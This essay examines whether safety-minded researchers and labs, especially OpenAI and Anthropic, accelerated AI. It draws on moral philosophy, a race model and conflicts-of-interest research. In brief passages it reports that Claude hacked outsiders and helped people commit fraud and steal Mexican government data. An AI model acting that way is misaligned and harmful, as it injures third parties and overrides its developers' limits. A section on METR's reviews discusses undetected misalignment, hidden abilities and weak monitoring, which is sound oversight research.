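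Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, guessed that everyone with effective altruist or similar motives who worked at OpenAI together sped up AI by six months to three years. He noted that his guess was larger than those of other people he had talked to, and he showed no calculation. He has also written that "if the compute is there, the AGI will come", which seems to imply that individuals can do little to change when it arrives. The two views are consistent if OpenAI's staff sped up AI mainly by persuading companies to buy the computers sooner.

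Remmelt Ellen guesses at a still larger effect, that OpenAI's existence brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. At the other extreme, Paul Christiano's "wild" guess is that his own work brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

These people disagree less than their figures suggest, because Christiano imagines history without one person, Greenblatt without a large group, and Ellen without a whole company. They also measure different things. Releasing a chatbot a year early doesn't necessarily mean that AI able to replace human researchers will arrive a year early, since that may depend on chip factories and power stations that take a fixed time to build. But an early success can attract money and talent that speed up every later step, and the labs now use their models to help build the next ones. Nobody has a good way of telling which effect is larger.

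Others would very likely have built language models if these people had not. The models would plausibly have arrived almost as soon without any one researcher, but that is doubtful without OpenAI as a whole, where a delay of a year or more is quite possible.

### The hardware overhang

Some people at OpenAI argued that it was safer for advanced AI to arrive early. Chips get better every year whether or not anyone trains large models on them. If AI developers hold back, unused computing power builds up, and the first company to stop holding back can make an enormous jump in capability. This unused power is called a hardware overhang.

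Suppose the computation a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. After ten years of restraint, a company would get 16 times as much computation for the same money. It might go from a model that can barely write a paragraph to one that can do a scientist's job, and nobody would have studied anything in between. If companies scale up as soon as they can, each model is only somewhat stronger than the last. Researchers can then find out how the weaker ones fail, and governments have some warning.

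Altman made a version of this argument in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* in 2023. A former OpenAI researcher who often heard it there thinks the effect was real and probably outweighed the safety research people would have done in the extra time. But they think scaling early did more harm than good overall, partly because the field of AI safety had less time to grow. They also suspect that OpenAI's staff found the argument convincing because it suited them.

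Making this argument is no sign of caution, because it supports going as fast as the available chips allow, which a company that cared only about winning would do anyway. Trying to keep the supply of chips from growing would be a better sign. Altman instead asked investors in the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere to pay for a vast expansion of chip manufacturing.

The argument was also stronger in 2019 than it is now. Video games and ordinary cloud computing then paid for most of the chips that AI developers used, so the overhang would have grown even without those developers. Since ChatGPT, demand for AI has led companies to build chip factories and data centres. A lab that scales up today uses some of the spare computing power but also gives chipmakers a reason to produce more.

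No one can fully rely on both the overhang argument, that OpenAI's scaling prevented a sudden jump, and the replaceability argument, that rivals would have scaled up just as soon. OpenAI could have prevented a jump only by scaling up well before rivals would have, which would have moved the technology forward a good deal.

### George the chemist

Even if the defenders are right that somebody else would have done the work, it is a separate question whether that excuses the person who did it.

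In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams invented a well-known case about this in *Against Utilitarianism*. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find a job. His health is poor, and his wife has to work, which puts a strain on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The older man answers that refusing won't make the job or the laboratory go away, and that the job would go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and would pursue the research more zealously.

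A utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences for everyone's welfare, has to tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2019) explains that Williams objected to the doctrine of negative responsibility, which makes us responsible for what other people do if we could have prevented it. On that view, George must answer for the zealous chemist's research as if it were his own. Williams thought this left out our special responsibility for what we do ourselves. He also believed that a person who must drop his deepest commitments whenever somebody else is about to behave badly has lost his integrity.

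The utilitarian can reply that George is putting his own integrity ahead of other people's welfare. If the zealous chemist's weapons kill a thousand more people than George's would have, the victims' families may not care much about George's integrity. Williams did not claim that consequences never matter, and this reply gets stronger as the stakes rise.

George's position is also better than that of most people who built language models. He would fill an existing post that another chemist would take if he refused. An engineer who joins a frontier lab may be in the same position, but the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic added new competitors instead of replacing existing ones. The older chemist's argument also assumes that George will work with less zeal than his rival, whereas Dario Amodei's team at OpenAI trained a model ten times larger than any comparable one, which reluctant researchers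 would not have done.

### Harms that many people cause together

Nobody built language models alone, which makes it less plausible that people deserve blame only for the difference they make. Derek Parfit attacked that premise in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed. Each gunman can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, so the premise implies that neither is to blame for the death, which is absurd. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act makes no difference by itself.

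To exclude innocent people, Derek Parfit defined the group that together causes a harm as the smallest group whose members would have prevented it had they all acted differently. If two gunmen each fire a fatal shot at the same person, that group includes both gunmen and no bystanders. The group is much harder to define for language models. Preventing them altogether would have required restraint from many people at Google and Nvidia who had never warned anybody about AI. A smaller group, perhaps a few dozen people at OpenAI, could have delayed them. Parfit's principle therefore supports blaming safety-minded people more for the timing of language models than for their existence.

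Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that someone who judges acts only by their consequences can condemn such acts too. He imagined a butcher who orders another 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, but nobody knows which one it will be, so each purchase leads on average to one more chicken being raised. Investment in AI comes in similar lumps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 papers together lead the industry to start a year earlier, and that each was equally likely to be the one that tipped a decision. Then each paper brought the technology forward by an average of 1/200 of a year, or about two days. A small individual figure like Christiano's is therefore compatible with a large effect from everyone's work together.

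Kagan thought that every case of collective harm must contain triggers like the butcher's order, but Julia Nefsky disagreed in a reply published the same year. Parfit had described a thousand torturers, each of whom turns up a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. The victim ends up in agony, yet no single turn may have made the pain noticeably worse, just as no single grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap. If so, no torturer has a chance of triggering the harm, and Kagan's calculation, which depends on that chance, does not apply.

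Nefsky argues in *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) that an act can play a real part in bringing about an outcome even if it makes no difference. The test is whether, at the time, the outcome might still have failed to happen because too few people acted that way. Nefsky was writing mainly about doing good, but the test also works for harm. In 2019 it was still unclear whether anyone would pay to train giant models, so work on GPT-3 passes easily. By 2026, with hundreds of billions of dollars committed, it's harder to argue that large models might fail to arrive because too few people work on them.

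### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

Functional decision theory, which Tallinn raised against his own policy, offers another way to reject the excuse that one person changes nothing. If a hundred talented people are each thinking of joining a frontier lab because the other 99 will, and they all reason the same way, each should compare what happens if all hundred join with what happens if all hundred refuse.

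Wei Dai doubted that people's choices are linked closely enough for the theory to apply to them. It suits two copies of the same computer program, but two people considering the same job differ in their attitudes to risk, their trust in the founders and their moral views, and any of these differences can change whether they take it. Dai also thinks the theory is too unfinished for anyone to know how to use it in practice.

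Dai is probably right that the strict version fails, but people also influence one another in the ordinary way. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic read many of the same books and knew many of the same people, and when respected members of a small community start a lab, others take it as permission. So each founder has a reason to consider the example they set, even without any unusual decision theory.

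In a 2023 article for Time, Katja Grace of AI Impacts illustrated the danger of each person making the exception for themselves. Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but someone thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first, more carefully than Bob would. A post on the AI Impacts blog adds that many people may be racing by mistake, so their racing doesn't show that it is their best strategy, even selfishly, and that people who assume their rivals will never stop have no reason to try talking to them.

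The premise that language models were coming anyway was true partly because so many capable people believed it and acted on it, which makes it a weaker defence. An individual could reasonably treat everyone else's behaviour as fixed, but the leaders of the main labs had much less reason to, because they knew one another and could have negotiated.

### What safety gain would pay for a lost year

Someone who did speed up AI may still have done more good than harm, if the same work also made it safer. We can calculate how much safer it would have to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a group of people stay out of AI. Their participation brings the technology one year closer, and each year of preparation would have lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Taking part therefore raises the chance to 11%, and their safety work has to lower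 it by one point just to break even. In general,

*s* = *t* × *r*

where *s* is the safety gain needed in percentage points, *t* is the number of years by which they bring the technology forward, and *r* is the number of points that a year of preparation is worth. Here is what the published guesses would require if *r* is 1:

| Who or what sped up AI | Guess | Safety gain needed |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days | About 0.01 points |
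| The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks (Christiano) or 8 to 16 weeks (Habryka) | 0.02 to 0.3 points |
| GPT-3's effect on Google and DeepMind | 1 to 18 months (Cottier) | 0.1 to 1.5 points |
| Effective altruists and similar people at OpenAI | 6 months to 3 years (Greenblatt) | 0.5 to 3 points |

The figures for GPT-3 are probably too high, because Cottier estimated the speed-up in language models, not in the powerful AI that might cause a catastrophe.

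Even small numbers in this table represent large harms. One percentage point of extinction risk is 80 million expected deaths, and losing even three days amounts to about 660,000. These numbers therefore contradict the premise that getting the technology slightly sooner does little harm, unless something good comes of the lost time.

The value of *r* is the weakest part of the calculation. The former OpenAI researcher guessed that the harm from a year's acceleration is less than one percentage point. The harm also depends on what people would have done with the year. Some preparation, such as passing laws or training new researchers, takes time however advanced the models are, and an earlier arrival leaves less time for it. Other preparation requires advanced models to study, so it can start sooner if the models arrive sooner.

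Getting advanced AI sooner could also save lives. About 60 million people die every year. If advanced AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, which is an extremely optimistic assumption, getting it a year sooner would save about that many lives, and the safety gain needed would drop from 1 point to 0.25. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will think this benefit is very small compared with the risk.

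A company that makes only its own systems safer has to reduce their risk by more. Suppose it has a one in four chance of building the system that determines whether there is a catastrophe. To lower the overall risk from 11% to 10%, it has to cut the risk from its own system from 11% to 7%. If its chance is one in ten, it has to cut that risk to 1%. If its chance is lower than one in 11, even a perfectly safe system can't make up for the lost year, unless the company also makes its rivals more careful.

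## The argument for building AI more safely than rivals

Dario Amodei says that Anthropic makes its own models safer and its rivals more careful, through what he calls a "race to the top."

### Amodei's case

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on the choices of developers and governments, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. For example, whether a criminal can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

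Amodei argues that if several organisations can build powerful AI, a careful one can reduce the danger from all of them. It can publish safety techniques for the others to adopt, and its good practices attract talented people, so rivals have to adopt those practices too. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

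He denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. But he thinks the strategy works best for the leading company, which can put more pressure on the others to improve, and he admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks a general pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

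The argument depends mostly on two factual claims. The first is that rivals will copy the leader's precautions more than they cut their own to catch up, and the second is that the leader will stay ahead without giving up its precautions.

### Earlier versions at DeepMind and OpenAI

Hassabis planned for a single project to develop advanced AI, without rivals, even careful ones. The plan failed when Musk and Altman founded a rival, OpenAI. Its founders initially hoped to beat Google.

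In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shared its values and took safety seriously, if that project came close to building AGI first. Under the charter, a typical trigger would be the other project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI nevertheless went on competing with Anthropic and Google.

Anthropic's version of the argument starts from the failure of the other two. It assumes that there will be several labs and that they won't merge or stand aside, so it relies on the other labs copying Anthropic's safety practices.

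### A model of the race

Two years before OpenAI was founded, Nick Bostrom and two colleagues at Oxford worked out mathematically what might happen if several teams competed to build the first powerful AI. Their paper, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), appeared in a journal in 2016.

Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

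A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. There are *n* teams, they all choose the same *s*, and each wins one race in *n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, two things change:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*μ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e* to it, because a rival's AI would have succeeded with probability *s*.
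- In the 1/*n* of races that it would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε. This costs it ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. Therefore

*s* = *μ* / (*en*)

or complete safety, if that comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 75% with four.

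Enmity between teams affects the risk as much as the number of teams does. With three teams, halving enmity (*e*) lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 33%, a larger reduction than removing a team would bring. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. OpenAI's founders instead reduced trust and added another team.

An extra team can reduce the danger in one situation, when each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 4, so that skill counts for much more than corner-cutting, a third team lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 3.1%. With *μ* at 1, it raises the chance from 55.6% to 62.5%.

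### Adding a careful newcomer

The teams in this model are all alike, so it doesn't directly cover a company that is more careful than its rivals. But a small extension does. Start with the two teams whose AI has a 50% chance of causing a disaster, and add a third whose AI has only a 20% chance. If the newcomer wins one race in three, the total risk is

1/3 × 20% + 2/3 × *r*

where *r* is the risk from the other two teams' AI. If they carry on as before, *r* stays at 50% and the total falls to 40%. If they copy some of the newcomer's precautions and *r* drops to 40%, the total falls to 33%. But if they react to a third competitor as the model predicts, *r* rises to 67% and the total to 51%, slightly worse than if the newcomer had stayed away. The newcomer does good as long as *r* stays below 65%.

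This example is too favorable to the newcomer, because a team that takes more precautions should win less often. Suppose instead that the third team insists on complete safety, has no more talent than the others, and tells them so. With *μ* and *e* at 1, it wins only about 4% of races. The other two teams cut their safety from 50% to 48%, and the total risk stays at almost exactly 50%. One team's complete safety barely reduces the risk unless that team is also better at building AI or makes its rivals more careful.

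The model leaves out that real companies release AI systems every few months, learn from each other's failures and answer to governments, so it can't refute Amodei. It does give a rough estimate of how much a safer company would have to improve its rivals' habits to offset the pressure it puts on them as another competitor.

### What rivals copied

The best example of imitation is the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a voluntary statement of the safeguards a lab will apply as its models become more capable. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and promised to pause training if its safeguards weren't ready. OpenAI followed with a similar framework that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Anthropic can't take all the credit, because the evaluation group now called METR had developed the idea, and the British government was pressing the labs for such documents before its AI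 summit in November 2023. But even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long attack on the company, grants that it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The outcome of a newer example is still undecided. In autumn 2026, Anthropic agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Amodei points out that a White House accord has since recommended similar steps to the whole industry, but they are not yet standard practice.

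### The exchange with Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic was and listed nine of its recent actions, which Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Some were signs of a company racing as hard as it could: a team designing its own chips, computing deals worth $500 billion, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Others concerned its safety policy and its dealings with Congress.

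Amodei replied with nine decisions he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. The most striking concerns Mythos, a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first models of this class in February but kept them from the general public until June, when stronger safeguards were ready. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. Amodei estimated that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

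He also mentioned safeguards against biological weapons so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The company had refused to sell to Chinese-controlled firms, supported limits on chip exports, and quarrelled with the US Department of War. It had also given 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Mowshowitz agrees that these decisions had serious downsides, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei dismissed four of Calvin's items as ordinary business and defended two changes to Anthropic's safety policy as necessary flexibility. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the other three better. Two of these were a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude, Anthropic's model, had hacked outsiders, and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place".

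Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, which many critics doubt. It is weaker evidence about the total risk, because a decision can cost a company a lot of money without helping other people much. The Mythos delay probably helped most, since it gave defenders four months to repair their systems. But by October Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Holding back a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model for its own research.

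### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

When Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, he had some grounds for thinking it would not advance the frontier of AI. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes Amodei saying on a podcast in the company's early days that "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or trying to build much bigger models than other organisations. Anthropic acted accordingly for a while. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for research until March 2023, by which time ChatGPT dominated the market.

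In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 and said the largest version beat GPT-4 on common tests. Since then the company has tried to have the best model, and by 2026 its chief executive was arguing that its whole strategy works better when it is ahead of its rivals.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this dispute in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), before he joined the company in late 2025. He accepts that early investors seem to have thought Anthropic had made a commitment, and that its reputation among people worried about AI probably benefited. But he thinks the reluctance was real, because Anthropic made sacrifices for it, and that giving up a sincere intention is different from breaking a promise.

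That seems right, though incomplete. Nobody has produced a written commitment, and people who badly wanted a restrained AI company may have mistaken hopeful remarks for one. But a company that raises money partly on that impression ought to correct it, and Moskovitz's belief suggests that Anthropic didn't do so clearly.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic promised in writing to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control, but it dropped that commitment in version 3 of the RSP, in 2026. Critics had already complained about smaller changes. Carlsmith lists two: Anthropic had not defined the tests for its next level of danger by the time it trained models at the current one, and it had loosened its rules against theft so that they no longer covered employees with access to a model's parameters. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a weaker "frontier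 compliance framework" alongside the RSP, with nothing binding about models it uses only internally.

The change follows from the race to the top, because a company that stops alone loses the lead and most of the influence that was supposed to justify building AI. But the promise was valuable because it would have applied even when keeping it put the company at a disadvantage. In the race model, a company that relaxes its precautions whenever its rivals do is no different from any other third team, and adding a third team usually increases the danger.

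Heidy Khlaaf, quoted in AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, thinks Anthropic's policies have always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harm. Claude has already helped people commit fraud and steal data from the Mexican government.

### METR's reviews

Anthropic now publishes detailed reports on the dangers of its models, and outsiders have begun to check them. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company had missed. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low.

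METR reviewed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on October 20. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect an increase in risk. Material that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

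This matters for Amodei's argument because that argument is about how a company builds AI. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a careless company's equally capable models would be nearly as safe, and that protection weakens as models improve.

It may already be weakening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), written with much fuller access, looked in November at the danger that AI will speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

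### Lobbying

Amodei says a careful leader can bring about "appropriate societal guardrails," among other things. CA23 also concedes that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. How Anthropic has used that influence is therefore a fair test of this argument.

In 2024 California's legislature considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have made developers of the largest models write and follow safety plans. The original version let the state's attorney general sue a company for poor precautions before anything had gone wrong. In July Anthropic said it would support the bill only if it was amended, and asked legislators to drop that power and a proposed new state agency. The legislators made many of the requested changes. Amodei then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

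The amendments Anthropic sought moved enforcement towards the period after a disaster, and a lawsuit can't help after extinction. On a sympathetic reading, Anthropic wanted a bill that could pass and helped to improve one, but it is odd for a company that takes extinction seriously to have used its influence this way.

Anthropic did better the next year, when it backed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Amodei told Calvin that the company had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed, at a time when supporting AI regulation was politically risky.

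In October 2026 the press obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The bill would have overridden parts of state law and required the Commerce Department to persuade a court before it could block a dangerous model. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a government needs to take such a model down first and debate it later, because some mistakes with frontier AI can't be undone. He didn't think the bill was clearly better than passing nothing.

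Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, answered that the draft took its definition of catastrophic risk from California law and that states would keep important powers. He promised to revise the part on state law, and agreed that the bar for blocking a model shouldn't be so high that officials never use the power. The concessions are sensible, but Anthropic made them only after the leak. It had still been offering the draft in September, the month Amodei publicly called for the industry to slow down.

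### OpenAI and Google DeepMind on the same measures

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety framework | September 2023 | December 2023 | May 2024 |
| Later conditions or retreats | Dropped its promise to pause alone (2026) | Said it might relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without them (2025) | Called its safeguards recommendations for the industry as a whole (2025) |
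| SB 1047 | Sought weaker enforcement, then gave qualified support | Opposed it | Google opposed it |
| Longest delays before release | Claude, about a year; Mythos, four months | GPT-2, nine months; GPT-4, about seven months | Google's chatbots, more than two years |

Anthropic has the best record of the three companies on legislation and was the first to adopt a framework. All three have since made their precautions depend on what the others do, Anthropic last, which suggests that companies also lead each other to weaken their precautions. OpenAI added its condition to its framework a year before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

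Each company has also abandoned a promise that once reassured people. OpenAI promised computing power to its alignment team, then dissolved the team. Google removed a ban on using AI for weapons from its principles in 2025, although DeepMind's founders had not wanted militaries to use their work.

Google held back longest, mostly because it feared embarrassment. If a delay makes the world safer, the motive doesn't change that, so anyone who credits Anthropic for the months it held Mythos back should credit Google too. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do next, and Google's restraint ended within weeks of ChatGPT's success.

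OpenAI also took a competitive risk in November 2026, when it published figures showing how quickly its basic models were improving, which labs normally keep secret. Shaya Zarkesh, who had left Anthropic three months earlier, called this "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that its competitors would do the same, but also noted that a speed limit based on such figures might suit OpenAI.

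### How caution can become a reason to race

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led a team that built research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that when people believe their own company is the safest, keeping it ahead seems altruistic. Each compromise that protects the lead then looks like a service to humanity, and any decision that might lose the lead requires a very strong justification.

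In Zarkesh's account, Anthropic's strategy drifted accordingly. The company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it meant to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh also says the strategy affects how Anthropic sees other companies, because the case for racing depends on distrusting them. Anyone who comes to think better of OpenAI has to think worse of their own work. This distrust is the enmity in the race model, which predicts that enmity makes everyone less careful.

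Zarkesh also gives Anthropic a lot of credit for valuable alignment research, for delaying its next big training run and for moving many capabilities researchers to safety. Zarkesh's overall verdict is that Anthropic has probably sped up the race more than it has helped, but this is one person's judgment. The drift in Anthropic's position is easier to check, and it matches the public record on advancing the frontier and on the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

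In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares of MIRI (writing as So8res, 2026) doesn't claim to know whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that seem to require it. Soares writes that when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he really believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. His closest answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". The low end of Amodei's own estimate is one in ten, and few people would describe a bridge's chance of collapsing that way if it were one in ten.

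Amodei can answer that he has since proposed laws to slow the whole industry down, including Anthropic. Those proposals are an attempt to change the circumstances, but they came late, since he had warned of an arms race in 2017. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 warning about extinction, accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build the self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous.

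According to CA23, Anthropic's behaviour suggests that its plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, stop there to spend its lead on alignment research, then finish the job and gamble on using the result to end the danger for good. CA23 grants that this is one of very few plans anyone has fully laid out, that it might be the best one if misalignment turned out to be negligible, and that Anthropic's models plainly misbehave less than OpenAI's. The first objection is that Anthropic will probably have less than a month's lead.

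In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) defends a similar plan as a backup to a global pause, which he would much prefer. If governments can't arrange a pause, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to be as far ahead as possible, so that they can stop together for as long as their joint lead allows and study AIs that are close to superintelligence. He therefore rejects the view that such companies must stop now, whatever others do. He calls the plan dangerous, and its value depends on how long the lead is. Six months might allow some useful research, but three weeks would hardly be enough to find out what had gone wrong.

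### Carlsmith's reasons for joining

Carlsmith agrees with much of the critics' case even though he took a job at Anthropic. He puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic plays an important part in that. He doesn't believe Anthropic or anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone, and that cures and economic growth don't justify it. The only justification he finds workable is that someone else might build it anyway.

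He joined for three main reasons. He had a chance to help write the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave, work he thought he was unusually well suited to. He also expects Anthropic to do some good things that only a frontier lab can do well, such as studying dangerous behaviour in the newest models and telling the public about it. Finally, he feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that this comparison has to account for what all its staff would be doing instead.

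Anthropic might still do more harm than good overall, but Carlsmith thinks this wouldn't settle whether he should work there. A new employee usually strengthens whatever a company is already doing, so joining a harmful one is harmful by default. But one person's work there can still do more good than harm, and he knows safety researchers at worse companies whose work he thinks is right.

He also considers the decision-theoretic argument that Anthropic should stop because it would want every lab to stop. He answers that some competitors plan to continue regardless, so Anthropic's stopping wouldn't mean that they stop too. This is a good reply to an argument about people who reason alike, but it doesn't address the ordinary influence that the race to the top relies on. Rivals who notice Anthropic's caution would presumably also notice when it hurries.

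One reader told Carlsmith that his essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. He had already partly answered this by arguing that a pause is meant to buy time to learn how to make AI safe, so somebody has to do the learning, and that people inside a lab can also support limits on it.

His case is stronger for an employee with a specific safety job than for Anthropic's founders or the people who train its most capable models. It also depends on Anthropic acting well later, and he is wary of assuming that the company would do the right thing if that would cripple its business. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and give away its alignment research, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

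## Conflicts of interest

When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he decided to accept shares in it, at least for the time being. If the company ever ought to drop out of the race to build advanced AI, almost everyone with a say in the decision will lose money by agreeing. This is a conflict of interest, where money, status or personal ties could bias a judgment someone is trusted to make. It doesn't imply dishonesty. We expect a judge to step aside when her brother is on trial, even if she would have treated him fairly.

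### How honest people reach biased conclusions

In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for about $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Before they bargained, each privately guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess. Plaintiffs guessed about $18,500 more than defendants when both knew their roles before reading the file, but only about $7,000 more when they learned their roles afterwards. The bonus left them no reason to lie about their guesses, so their roles seem to have affected how they read the file.

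It is therefore better to form a view of AI risk before joining a lab than after, and Carlsmith points out that he did. But having formed a view beforehand helps less with questions that come up later, such as whether next month's model is safe to release.

People are also bad at noticing such effects in themselves. In a 2001 survey of trainee doctors by Michael Steinman and colleagues, 61% said that drug companies' promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed this of other doctors. One Anthropic employee who holds shares told Carlsmith's readers that they had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. That may well be true, but most of the doctors also believed they were unaffected. The same employee thought, plausibly, that colleagues, a secure job and the pleasure of being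 in the know were much stronger sources of bias than equity, which is itself a reason for concern.

A lab can end up with a one-sided staff without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 1,000 researchers are evenly divided over whether frontier labs do more harm than good. If half of the optimists and a tenth of the pessimists would take a job at one, the labs hire 250 optimists and 50 pessimists. Five out of six employees then think the work is worthwhile, and they hear the same view from most of their colleagues.

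People outside the labs hold back criticism for ordinary social reasons. The field is so small that anyone who criticises a lab is probably criticising a friend, a former colleague or someone who may assess their next grant application. Politeness alone kept Wei Dai from saying for two years that he had refused to invest in Anthropic.

### What happened in drug trials

Medicine has the best evidence of how funding affects research. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. The papers compared studies funded by drug or device makers with other studies. The industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion.

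The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks of quality, and better on keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. In 2006, Stephan Heres and colleagues looked at trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with one another and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored trials. The title of their paper begins *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. The innocent explanation, that companies pay to test the drugs they expect to work, can't account for such contradictory results. A company can get them without faking anything, by choosing the rival drug's dose, the symptoms to measure and the length of the trial.

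### Why disclosure can make advice worse

The usual remedy is to make people declare their interests. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Participants guessed the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate guesses. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar up close.

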